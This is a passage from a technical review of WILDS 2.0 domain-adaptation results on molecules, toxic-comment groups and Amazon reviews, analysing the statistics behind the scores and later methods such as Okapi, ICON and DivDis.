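Drug researchers use experiments called assays to test whether molecules have a particular biological effect. In OGB-MolPCBA, the model gets a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as lines between them, and predicts whether the molecule is active in each of 128 assays. Many labels are missing because not every molecule was tested in every assay. The training set has 350,343 molecules. The test set has 43,793 molecules, whose scaffolds (core structures) do not appear in the training set.

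The score is average precision. For each assay, the model ranks the molecules from most to least likely to be active. At each active molecule, precision is the share of molecules ranked so far that are active, and average precision is the mean of these shares. With two active molecules, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%. A model that predicts that every molecule is inactive may have high accuracy, but it scores well here only if it ranks the active molecules near the top.

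| Method | New scaffolds (OOD) | Compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 (0.1) | – |
| Noisy Student | 27.5 (0.1) | −0.8 |
| CORAL | 26.6 (0.2) | −1.7 |
| DANN | 20.4 (0.8) | −7.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 19.7 (0.1) | −8.6 |

The scores vary so little between replicates that even Noisy Student's small deficit is unlikely to be due to chance. This dataset has no separate in-distribution test set, so it isn't clear whether the methods also did worse on familiar scaffolds.

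Active molecules are rare, which probably hurts Pseudo-Label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) found that only four of the 128 assays had at least 1,000 training results with at least 5% of them positive. When most results are negative, nearly all of a model's confident predictions are "inactive". Training on them could teach the model more about typical inactive molecules while lowering its predictions for the few active ones. Noisy Student's labels would also have been mostly "inactive", but it lost less than a point, so Pseudo-Label's constant updating of its labels may have mattered as well.

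The methods that used unlabeled data also trained less on the labeled molecules, making 25 to 100 passes over them, depending on the batch ratio, while ERM made 200. This may hurt performance more here than on datasets with few labels.

### Where the unlabeled molecules came from

Sagawa and colleagues drew 5 million molecules at random from PubChem, a public chemical database. To decide which ones belonged to the target domains, they gave each molecule a *Morgan fingerprint*, a list of 1,024 zeros and ones in which each 1 marks some small arrangement of atoms in the molecule. They compared every unlabeled molecule with every labeled one by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of 1s that two fingerprints share divided by the number of positions where either has a 1. If one fingerprint has 40 ones, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

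WILDS 2.0 assigned each unlabeled molecule to the scaffold group of its most similar labeled molecule, which put 517,048 unlabeled molecules in the target groups. These groups are the smallest in the dataset, with exactly one labeled molecule each, so there are about 12 unlabeled molecules for every test molecule.

An unlabeled molecule in a target group doesn't necessarily have that group's scaffold. It is in the group because the labeled molecule it most resembles is a test molecule from that group, and the description of the procedure mentions no minimum similarity. Some "target" molecules could therefore be quite unlike any molecule in the test set.

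Chemists don't choose molecules for lab testing at random, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this could create another, undocumented shift between the labeled and unlabeled data. The test molecules come from the labeled collection, so they were selected the same way as the training molecules. CORAL and DANN penalize all differences between the labeled and unlabeled sets, including those caused by this selection. Removing those differences wouldn't improve the test score and could discard useful information.

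Differences between scaffolds may also be useful. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* compares methods that seek features common to all scaffolds with one that models how scaffolds differ. The method that models the differences did best on all four assays.

### Replacing augmentation with several models

Augmentation is hard to design for molecules because a small change can alter the property being predicted. Removing one carbon atom and two hydrogens from ethanol, the alcohol in wine, gives methanol, which can blind people who drink it. Wu's 30 datasets focus on *activity cliffs*, pairs of similar molecules with very different activity. A FixMatch-style rule that similar molecules should get the same prediction would be wrong for these pairs.

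Tirsgaard, Fredsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus*, leave the molecule unchanged and train several models at once. For an unlabeled molecule u, the target is the average prediction f̄(u), and model k minimizes

L_k = L_lab + γ · average of D(f_k(u), f̄(u)),

where D measures the difference between the two predictions and γ is a weight. The average is a reasonable target because, for squared error,

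error of the average = average error − average squared distance of the models from their average.

Suppose the true value is 1.0 and two models predict 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean prediction is 0.9, which has a squared error of 0.01. The difference, 0.09, is the squared distance of each prediction from that mean. The method needs no confidence threshold and works for regression as well as classification. But if all the models make the same mistake, averaging does not correct it.

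The researchers tested this on OGB-MolPCBA by hiding 90% of the training labels. The table gives average precision in percent for three types of network.

| Network | One model, labels only | One model, consensus | Four models averaged, labels only | Four models averaged, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13.68 | 14.76 | 15.78 | 15.85 |
| GIN | 14.21 | 14.96 | 15.67 | 15.67 |
| GatedGCN | 16.15 | 17.01 | 17.79 | 17.81 |

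Single models gained about 0.8 to 1.1 points from the unlabeled molecules, while averages of four models gained almost nothing. On this dataset, averaging four models trained only on labeled molecules did better than any single model trained with consensus. The method's practical advantage is that screening millions of molecules takes less compute with one network than with four. Tirsgaard and colleagues chose γ on another dataset, so better tuning might increase the gains.

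This is an easier setting than WILDS 2.0. The unlabeled molecules are training molecules with their labels hidden, so there is no selection bias between the labeled and unlabeled sets, and few labeled molecules remain. WILDS uses all 350,343 labeled training molecules, so unlabeled data can help less.

Another of their experiments used unlabeled molecules from a different collection. The task was to predict an electronic property of small molecules in the QM9 dataset, with all its training labels available. Consensus reduced a single model's error from 22.4 to 20.8. Pretraining the network to correct small displacements of the atoms reduced it to 19.3, and combining consensus with displacement training before and during the main training reduced it to 15.5. Unlabeled molecules from another collection can therefore be quite useful without label-preserving augmentation. However, the displacement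 task needs the atoms' 3D positions, which the OGB-MolPCBA graphs don't contain. The test molecules also came from the same collection as the labeled ones.

### Missing augmentations or unhelpful data?

Sagawa and colleagues emphasize that the methods that succeeded on WILDS relied heavily on image augmentation, which limits their use on other kinds of data. This best explains the results on GlobalWheat, where FixMatch and SwAV were not run and Noisy Student ran without its main source of noise. It explains less about the molecules, because CORAL and DANN don't need augmentation and still scored below ERM. On PovertyMap, every method had augmentation, though it may have been badly suited to satellite images.

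None of the three datasets has a fully-labeled ERM run. Low scores here, unlike those on the land-use and wildlife images, could therefore also mean that the unlabeled examples contain little useful information.

Researchers could use existing data to estimate roughly how much labels from the test domains would help. In the first fold, PovertyMap has 3,963 labeled images from the test countries, so they could train on half of these and test on the rest. The same approach would work for wheat sessions with enough photographs. For molecules, they could set aside some assayed molecules with test-like scaffolds and use them in training, first without their labels and then with them, which would also remove the selection bias.

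## Toxic comments and product reviews (CivilComments and Amazon)

CivilComments and Amazon measure a model's performance on particular groups of comments or reviewers, and unlabeled text did not clearly improve either score. Fully-labeled ERM, which trains with true labels for the extra text, gained only two or three points, so the other methods had little to gain.

### Sixteen groups of comments

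In CivilComments, a model predicts whether a comment on an online article is toxic. At least ten crowdworkers rated each labeled comment, and the majority decided its label. Crowdworkers also marked whether the comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, or White. The identities mentioned may differ from the author's own.

WILDS splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and harmless ones, which gives 16 groups. The score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Splitting by label matters because a model could be equally accurate on comments about Muslims and comments about women while wrongly flagging harmless comments about Muslims and missing toxic ones about women. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. At least 46% of the test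 comments mention none of the eight and don't affect the score.

The original benchmark paper, *WILDS* (2020), reports the accuracy on each group for a model trained to balance its losses on toxic and harmless comments. The table shows these accuracies in percent and the number of test comments in each group.

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Accuracy | Toxic comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
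| Male | 12,092 | 88.4 | 2,203 | 75.1 |
| Female | 14,179 | 90.0 | 2,270 | 73.7 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0 | 1,216 | 73.7 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6 | 1,260 | 69.2 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7 | 1,627 | 72.1 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4 | 520 | 72.0 |
| Black | 3,335 | 72.2 | 1,537 | 79.6 |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4 | 2,246 | 78.8 |

The model missed 31% of the toxic comments that mention Christians and flagged 28% of the harmless ones that mention Black people. Lowering the threshold for flagging comments would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones, so adjusting the threshold can't raise the score by much.

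Some groups are also small. In a group of 520 comments, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of test comments alone.

### Results on the comments

Toxic comments are a minority, and ordinary ERM tends to miss them. In the 2020 experiments, it classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the labeled data this way for every method, including their ERM baseline.

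| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Compared with ERM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully-labeled ERM | 69.4 (0.6) | +2.8 | 89.9 (0.1) |
| Pseudo-Label | 66.9 (2.6) | +0.3 | 90.3 (0.5) |
| ERM | 66.6 (1.6) | – | 89.8 (0.8) |
| Masked language modeling | 65.7 (2.3) | −0.9 | 89.4 (1.2) |

Neither method that used the comments without labels differs from ERM by as much as one standard error, and the experiment is too noisy to support a much stronger conclusion. If there were five replicates, as in the 2020 experiments, Pseudo-Label's gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Its true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.0, which includes both no benefit and the full benefit of true labels.

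The fully-labeled run used nearly seven times as many labeled comments as ERM and gained 2.8 points. In 2020, balancing the two classes gained 13.2 points without any new comments. That balanced model scored almost the same as the fully-labeled one (69.2% and 69.4%), although the two experiments used different batch sizes and tuning.

### More comments of the same kind

The 1,551,515 unlabeled comments come from the same website as the labeled ones, and 92% of them come from the same articles. They count as an extra domain only because nobody marked which identities they mention. The setting is therefore close to ordinary semi-supervised learning, where labeled and unlabeled data have the same source, and methods have hardly any shift between the two sets to adapt to.

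Adding more data with the same mix of groups doesn't change the proportion of rare groups. About 2.5% of the test comments are non-toxic and mention Black people. At that rate, the labeled training set would have about 6,700 such comments and the unlabeled set about 39,000. Training on both sets would include more of these comments, but their weight in the average loss would stay the same. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how group proportions affect robustness and describes resampling, which changes them directly, as a simple and effective baseline.

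Pseudo-labels can also repeat the bias that the score measures. If a model wrongly flags 28% of those 39,000 harmless comments, as the model in the table of groups would, nearly 11,000 of them are labeled toxic. A confidence threshold doesn't remove the errors where the model predicts "toxic" with high confidence because a comment mentions Black people.

Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. *WILDS* suggests that annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would limit any model's accuracy on those groups. There are too few comments in each group to check this by training a model on one group alone. Accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people is still low in recent work. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 44.0%, its lowest for any group.

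### The reviewer at the 10th percentile

In the Amazon dataset, a model reads a product review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. It trains on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and is tested on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. The score is the 10th percentile of the model's accuracies, calculated separately for each test reviewer.

| Method | 10th-percentile accuracy | Compared with ERM | Average accuracy |
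|---|---|---|---|
| Fully-labeled ERM, reviews by test reviewers | 56.4 (0.8) | +2.2 | 73.6 (0.1) |
| Fully-labeled ERM, reviews by extra reviewers | 54.7 (0.0) | +0.5 | 73.1 (0.1) |
| ERM | 54.2 (0.8) | – | 72.0 (0.1) |
| Masked language modeling | 53.9 (0.7) | −0.3 | 71.9 (0.4) |
| CORAL | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.9 | 71.7 (0.1) |
| DANN | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.9 | 71.7 (0.1) |
| Pseudo-Label | 52.3 (1.1) | −1.9 | 71.6 (0.1) |

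Each test reviewer has exactly 75 reviews, so one review changes that person's accuracy by 1.33 points, more than the 0.9-point gap between ERM and CORAL. A score of 53.3% means the model classified 40 of the 75 reviews correctly, and 54.7% means 41. CORAL and DANN have a standard deviation of zero because every run got 40 right. ERM's mean of 54.2% and standard deviation of 0.8 are what three runs would give if two got 41 right and one got 40.

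The score can therefore stay the same while many reviewers' accuracies change a little, then jump by more than a point. Average accuracy is a finer measure, because one of the 100,050 reviews barely changes it. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label had average accuracies 0.3 or 0.4 points lower than ERM's. With three replicates, this difference is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

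A likely reason is that these methods made only one or two passes over the labeled reviews, while ERM made three. CORAL and DANN also should have had almost no difference between the training and test reviews to correct, because the WILDS team assigned reviewers to the two sets at random.

### Why some reviewers are hard to predict

The 10th-percentile score would be below average even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, because 75 reviews are a small sample. *WILDS* calculates that chance alone would put it at 65.4% for a model with an average accuracy of 71.9%. The observed score was 53.8%, and accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, so most of the gap between this score and the average reflects real differences between reviewers.

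Some reviewers' ratings are hard to predict from what they write. One reviewer in the dataset gave five stars to a pair of shoes while calling them "decent" and complaining that the color fades quickly. No amount of unlabeled text would show that this reviewer gives such shoes five stars, because the text comes without ratings.

Whether a reviewer appears in the training data matters less. In 2020, the 10th-percentile score was 57.3% for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data and 53.8% for new reviewers, so a method that adapted perfectly to new reviewers might gain about 3.5 points.

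In the fully-labeled runs, adding 268,761 labeled reviews by the test reviewers raised the score by 2.2 points, while adding nearly 11 times as many by other people (2,927,841) raised it by only 0.5. Labels seem to help most when they show how the people in the test set rate products, which unlabeled reviews don't show.

### What the small gains from true labels mean

True labels added 23.9 points on the satellite images and 11.8 on the wildlife photographs, but only 2.8 on the comments and 2.2 on the reviews. Even a method that labeled every comment and review correctly could have scored only modestly higher than ERM.

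A partial success would also have been too small for these experiments to detect. If a method had recovered a quarter of the benefit of true labels, it would have gained about 0.7 points on the comments, half the standard error of Pseudo-Label's gain. On the reviews it would have gained about 0.6 points, less than half the points that one review is worth. The lack of improvement on text is therefore weak evidence against the methods, and counting these two datasets alongside the image datasets makes their overall record look worse than it should.

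### Why continued pretraining did not help

Masked language modeling, which trains a model to fill in hidden words, had worked well on text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on text from each task's field. The table gives F1 scores before and after this extra pretraining, averaged over five runs.

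| Task | Text | Labeled examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | Computer science papers | Up to 5,000 | 63.0 | 75.4 |
| SciERC | Computer science papers | Up to 5,000 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| ChemProt | Biomedical papers | Up to 5,000 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| HyperPartisan | News | Up to 5,000 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| RCT | Biomedical papers | More than 5,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| AGNews | News | More than 5,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
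| Helpfulness | Amazon reviews | More than 5,000 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | More than 5,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

Sagawa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the result on WILDS differs from earlier work. First, BERT's original training text is closer to online comments and product reviews than to scientific papers, so there was less left to learn. Second, WILDS scores models on particular groups, while the earlier work adapted models to a new kind of text.

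The results on reviews support the idea that a model learns less from further pretraining on familiar text. Gururangan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa further on 24.75 million Amazon reviews and gained only 1.4 points on the helpfulness task, less than one standard error, and 0.4 on film reviews. Reviews share many of their most common words with RoBERTa's original training text, while scientific papers share far fewer. But the model could still learn something from reviews, since pretraining only on the helpfulness task's text raised the score by 3.4 points, about two standard errors.

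The focus on groups can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining didn't raise average accuracy on WILDS either. Average accuracy with pretraining was 89.4% on CivilComments, compared with 89.8% for ERM, and 71.9% on Amazon, compared with 72.0% for ERM.

The amount of labeled data may matter as much as either of these reasons. In the table, no task with more than 5,000 labeled examples gained more than 1.4 points. RCT gained only 0.4, even though its biomedical text is unfamiliar to RoBERTa. When Gururangan and colleagues cut RCT's labeled data to 500 examples, the same pretraining raised the score from 79.3 to 82.5. CivilComments and Amazon each have about a quarter of a million labeled training examples, so, going by these results, they should gain little or nothing.

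### What has raised worst-group accuracy since

Later work has improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments mainly by changing how much each group counts in training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several such methods using BERT and does not describe using unlabeled comments.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
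|---|---|---|
| SCER | 74.0 (1.0) | 81.7 (0.4) |
| LISA | 73.7 (0.3) | 82.7 (0.1) |
| Resampling | 73.3 (0.5) | 82.2 (0.0) |
| Group DRO | 70.6 (1.2) | 81.8 (0.6) |
| ERM | 63.7 (1.1) | 85.4 (0.2) |

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups. SCER, the new method, compares the groups' average features. It derives a "spurious" direction from differences between identities within one class (such as toxic comments about women and toxic comments about Muslims) and a "core" direction from differences between toxic and harmless comments about the same identity. Training penalizes the classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core one.

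SCER's lead over plain resampling is only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. All four methods lowered average accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, so part of the worst-group gain comes at the expense of accuracy on other comments. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021, since even ERM's average is several points lower here.

*UNMASK* (2026) compares methods on the WILDS test set with its 16 groups. The best was *last-layer retraining*, which keeps a trained model's features fixed and refits only its final layer, often on data balanced across groups. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa. Both are less than 3 points above the 69.2% that class balancing alone reached in 2020 with a smaller model.

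The success of last-layer retraining suggests another reason why masked language modeling didn't help. If refitting one layer is enough to get better results, the features probably already contain much of the necessary information, and the model weighs them poorly. More pretraining changes the features but does nothing specific to correct the weights.

Most of these methods need to know which identities a comment mentions, at least for the data used to tune them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) sorts the methods it compares against by whether they use such group labels in training, validation or both. These labels may be becoming less necessary, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which doesn't use them, is competitive with last-layer retraining.

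Progress on the Amazon score is harder to judge. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), which introduced LISA, reports that the method had higher 10th-percentile accuracy than all its baselines but lower average accuracy than ERM. LISA uses only labeled reviews.

The unlabeled comments could still help balance the groups. *WILDS* suggests predicting which identities each additional comment mentions, then training with a method that uses groups. Identity mentions are fairly easy to predict from the text, and the 1.55 million comments probably include tens of thousands from groups that are scarce in the labeled data. This approach relies on the original dataset's toxicity labels for these comments, and the methods for unlabeled data don't use those labels. Someone without them would have to use pseudo-labels, which may repeat the model's errors on the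 groups that need help.

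## Later methods that report gains on the same data

The 2021 result may reflect the limits of the seven methods more than the limits of the unlabeled data. The fully labeled runs showed that the extra satellite and wildlife images contain useful information that the methods failed to extract. Later researchers have tried to extract more of it.

Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, explain why domain-invariant training and self-training might fail. Suppose a model learns to read digits from source images in which 0s tend to be dark and 1s light, but in the target images 0s tend to be light and 1s dark. The classifier learns to use color as well as shape, so some of its confident pseudo-labels on the target are wrong. Domain-invariant training can match the features of target 0s to those of source 1s and still meet its objective. Both approaches rely on what the model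 learned from the source and ignore how the target images cluster.

Three later methods use the unlabeled data differently. Okapi looks for similar examples in different domains, ICON looks for clusters, and DivDis looks for examples on which equally good classifiers disagree.

### Okapi: matching examples across domains

Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the benchmark paper in *Okapi*. They tested their method on iWildCam, PovertyMap and CivilComments because the 2021 methods had done poorly on those datasets.

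For each example, Okapi finds the most similar examples from other domains, judged by their features, and trains the network to make the features more alike. The objective is

L = L_lab + λ · average of ‖z − z′‖²,

where z is the example's feature list, scaled to length 1, and z′ is that of a match. Suppose the closest match to a labeled impala photograph is an unlabeled one from another camera. If it shows an impala in different light, the network learns to ignore the light. If it shows a gazelle, the network learns to confuse the two species.

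Okapi therefore drops poor matches, using a technique from studies that pair treated patients with similar untreated ones. A small classifier estimates each example's *propensity score*, the probability that the example belongs to the unlabeled set. Okapi discards examples with extreme scores, then rejects any pair whose scores are too far apart. For example, if the limits were 0.05 and 0.95 and the maximum gap were 0.2, a photograph scoring 0.98 would get no match, and photographs scoring 0.4 and 0.7 could not match each other. In principle this could remove species that appear only in the unlabeled photographs, because the classifier can learn to recognize them as unlabeled.

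Comparing every pair of images at each step would take too long, so Okapi stores recent features from a slowly changing copy of the network and searches those. When Bartlett and colleagues computed all the matches once, from a trained ERM model, the iWildCam score fell from 36.1 to 31.7. Updating the matches therefore helped on iWildCam, although constantly updating pseudo-labels seemed to hurt on the satellite images.

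The method doesn't require augmentation or class probabilities, so it also works on text and regression tasks. It suits iWildCam better than CORAL and DANN do because it always matches photographs from two different cameras.

### Okapi's gains depend on the network

For their main image results, Bartlett and colleagues replaced the benchmark's ResNets with ConvNeXt, a newer design, which they pretrained on ImageNet. They also ran everything with ResNets. The table gives scores in new domains, with standard deviations.

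| Network | Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | PovertyMap, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ERM | 33.3 (0.3) | 0.53 (0.09) |
| ConvNeXt | FixMatch | 35.2 (0.7) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| ConvNeXt | Okapi | 36.1 (0.9) | 0.55 (0.10) |
| ResNet | ERM | 29.7 (1.0) | 0.53 (0.08) |
| ResNet | FixMatch | 25.5 (1.4) | 0.53 (0.08) |
| ResNet | Okapi | 27.8 (0.3) | 0.52 (0.07) |

On iWildCam with ConvNeXt, Okapi beat ERM by 2.8 points, or about five standard errors. With a ResNet, it scored 1.9 points below ERM, or about three standard errors. FixMatch likewise gained 1.9 points with ConvNeXt and lost 4.2 with a ResNet.

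This is good evidence that the iWildCam photographs were usable, but it doesn't show that the first methods were wrong. FixMatch, one of those methods, beat ERM when it used a better network. Okapi's 0.9-point lead over FixMatch could be due to chance. FixMatch also helped on the satellite images only after better pretraining, probably because a stronger network makes fewer early errors.

The other two datasets add little. On PovertyMap, Okapi's lead of 0.02 is small compared with the variation between folds. Bartlett and colleagues also didn't use the unlabeled PovertyMap images from WILDS 2.0. They wanted the labeled and unlabeled images to come from different countries, so they used the images from the validation countries without their labels. Removing Okapi's filters lowered the correlation only from 0.55 to 0.54, though the prediction error rose more noticeably.

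On CivilComments, Okapi's worst-group accuracy was 69.7% (2.0), compared with 68.5% (2.2) for ERM in Bartlett and colleagues' own runs. With five replicates each, the 1.2-point gain is about 0.9 standard errors. The labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution, so matching comments across the two sets does not specifically connect comments about different identities.

### ICON: learning from clusters

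ICON (invariant consistency learning) gives the network two heads: the usual classifier and a head that sorts the unlabeled examples into as many clusters as there are classes. The clustering head learns to put two examples in the same cluster if their five largest features are in the same positions. It starts from random weights and trains without source labels, so it doesn't inherit the classifier's mistakes directly, although the two heads share a featurizer.

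ICON then trains the classifier to agree with the clusters. For two examples with predicted class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the similarity and the loss are

s = Σ p₁(k) p₂(k), loss = −ln s if they belong together and −ln(1 − s) if not.

Suppose the classifier gives two unlabeled digits the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for "zero" and "one". Their similarity is 0.26. The loss is 1.35 if the digits are in the same cluster and 0.30 if they are in different clusters. Because the loss depends only on whether two examples belong together, it can be computed without matching clusters to classes, and the source labels determine which cluster is which class.

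The same loss can be computed for labeled examples, which belong together if they have the same label. With B_S and B_T as the average losses on source and target pairs, the full objective is

L = L_lab + B_S + B_T + α L_self + β Var(B_S, B_T),

where L_self is an optional self-training loss. The variance term penalizes a classifier that fits one domain at the expense of the other. For WILDS, Yue and colleagues dropped B_S from the sum because the labeled loss already separates the source classes.

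In the digit example, a classifier that relies on color would split the target's cluster of zeros and raise B_T, so training pushes the classifier to rely on shape instead.

### ICON's two assumptions

Yue and colleagues prove that ICON learns the best classifier for both domains under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that each target cluster corresponds to one class. This fails if the target digits differ more clearly in color than in shape, because they then cluster by color. It may also fail for tissue, since two clusters could easily split the 95% of patches that are normal into two kinds of normal tissue. On iWildCam the assumption can't hold exactly, because 13% of the unlabeled photographs show species the model has no class for.

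The second is that only the class separates both the source classes and the target clusters. Suppose all the zeros are dark and all the ones are light in the source data, and the reverse is true in the target data. A classifier based on color then separates both sets perfectly but gets every target digit wrong, and the unlabeled images can't reveal the error. Yue and colleagues suggest collecting more varied unlabeled data, such as some dark zeros and light ones.

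The known limits on adaptation without target labels still apply, because the proof assumes that the target is not one of the cases where adaptation is impossible.

### ICON's results on all eight datasets

The table gives scores in the new domains as Yue and colleagues list them, with standard deviations for ERM and ICON.

| Dataset | ERM | Best 2021 method using unlabeled data | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
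| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 32.1, Noisy Student | 34.5 (1.4) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 91.4, SwAV | 93.8 (0.3) |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 37.8, Noisy Student | 39.9 (1.1) |
| PovertyMap | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.45, SwAV | 0.49 (0.04) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.0 (0.7) | 46.8, Noisy Student | 52.3 (0.2) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 27.5, Noisy Student | 28.3 (0.0) |
| CivilComments | 66.6 (1.6) | 66.9, Pseudo-Label | 68.8 (1.3) |
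| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.9, masked language modeling | 54.7 (0.0) |

ICON matched or beat ERM on every dataset, which no 2021 method did. This is the best evidence that the poor early results were due to the methods used. The FMoW result is the most convincing, since ICON leads ERM there by almost five standard errors and Noisy Student by almost three. On iWildCam and CivilComments, ICON leads ERM by a little more than two standard errors.

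The gains are still small compared with what true labels added. ICON gained 5.1 points on FMoW, where true labels added 23.9, and 2.3 points on iWildCam, where they added 11.8, or about a fifth as much in each case.

There was no gain on the molecules, and the 0.01 gain on PovertyMap is well within the noise. On Amazon, the 0.5-point gain amounts to less than one more correctly classified review for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and average accuracy was no higher than ERM's.

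Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on PovertyMap and the molecule dataset. Neither network was pretrained on other data, so both started with features learned only from the source data. The datasets also lack a clear number of classes, so the first assumption may fail.

The researchers with the strongest results also tried some other recent methods on WILDS 2.0. These either did worse than ERM or could not run on some types of data, so they too agree that most methods fail on this benchmark.

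### What ICON added besides clusters

ICON was not one fixed recipe. Yue and colleagues chose the self-training loss separately for each dataset:

| Self-training loss | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Noisy Student | iWildCam, FMoW |
| Pseudo-Label | CivilComments, Amazon |
| None | Camelyon17, PovertyMap, GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA |

They describe this as using the best self-training baseline for each dataset and leaving it out where self-training doesn't work well. If they made that choice from the published test scores, they used information from the test labels that a real user would not have. The Noisy Student version also differs from the 2021 one in that it makes new pseudo-labels at the start of every pass through the data.

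For the tumor, satellite and wildlife images, they also processed the features with two tools, EqInv and UMAP, to make the clusters follow the class more closely. EqInv is meant to bring out the features that determine the class, and UMAP compresses the features to 50 numbers before clustering. The main text lists both tools for all three datasets, but the appendix mentions UMAP only for iWildCam.

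On Camelyon17, ICON started from a network pretrained with SwAV on source and target images, so its score is best compared with SwAV's 91.4%. ICON improved on SwAV by 2.4 points, compared with 11.8 points over ERM. ICON's scores also varied much less than SwAV's. If all ten ICON runs started from the same pretrained weights, that would explain some of the difference in variation.

ICON may also have trained on more unlabeled data than the 2021 experiments did. Yue and colleagues list 42,445 unlabeled wheat photographs and 261,396 unlabeled PovertyMap images, whereas the 2021 experiments used 8,997 and 55,275. If ICON trained on all the listed images, it had almost five times as many for each dataset, which may explain part of its gain on wheat.

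Yue and colleagues measured the effect of each component only on two older benchmarks, Office-Home and VisDA:

| Training | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| FixMatch with cluster consistency | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| The same, with the variance term (ICON) | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| ICON with twice as many clusters as classes | 69.7 | 78.6 |
| ICON with half as many clusters as classes | 67.5 | 76.2 |

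Clusters clearly helped on these benchmarks, but only when their number matched the number of classes. The corresponding test on FMoW would run this version of Noisy Student with the same feature processing but no clusters. Without that test, the 2.1-point gain over the 2021 Noisy Student can't be credited to the clusters alone.

### DivDis: choosing between rules that fit equally well

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses a different problem, in which more than one rule fits the labeled data. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model can fit the data perfectly by classifying either the animals or the backgrounds. ERM learns one of these rules, usually the simpler, and there is no way to tell from the labeled data whether it is the right one.

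DivDis trains several heads, usually two, on one shared network. Each head must classify the labeled data correctly, but the heads' predictions on the unlabeled data must be statistically independent. If the unlabeled photographs include cows on sand, one head can learn to classify animals and the other to classify backgrounds. A person then labels a few of the photographs the heads disagree on most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

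DivDis minimizes the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Maximizing disagreement would not work, because one head could use the same features as the other and give the opposite answer. For two heads that each predict "cow" half the time, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or never agree. It is 0 if they agree on exactly half the photographs of each predicted class.

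This suits Camelyon17 well. ERM runs that did about equally well at the training hospitals performed very differently at the new one, as one would expect if several rules fit the training data.

DivDis reached 90.4% (1.8) on Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues compare this with five of the 2021 methods, the best of which is Noisy Student at 86.7%. Their table leaves out ERM, which scored 82.0%, and SwAV, which scored 91.4%, slightly higher than DivDis.

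The comparison is also unequal because DivDis by default uses 16 target labels to choose a head, while the 2021 methods had none. Choosing between two models can raise accuracy a lot when runs vary this much. If ERM's scores follow a bell curve, always picking the better of two runs would raise its average to about 86.2%, a gain half as large as DivDis's 8.4 points over ERM. With only 16 labels, the choice would sometimes be wrong, so the benefit would be smaller.

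Lee and colleagues tested whether choosing between models was enough, using bird photographs in which background and species always matched in training. Picking the better of two independently trained networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%, so training the heads to differ was essential on this dataset. The same test on Camelyon17 would show how much that training contributed to the 90.4%.

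It is also unclear which hospital the unlabeled patches came from. Lee and colleagues say they used the set named "val_unlabeled" and describe it as target data. But WILDS's *Get started* lists separate unlabeled sets for training, validation and test, and the validation hospital is the fourth, not the fifth. If DivDis used only patches from the fourth hospital, its result is more impressive in one respect, because it did well at the fifth without adapting to images from there.

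### An independent test of DivDis

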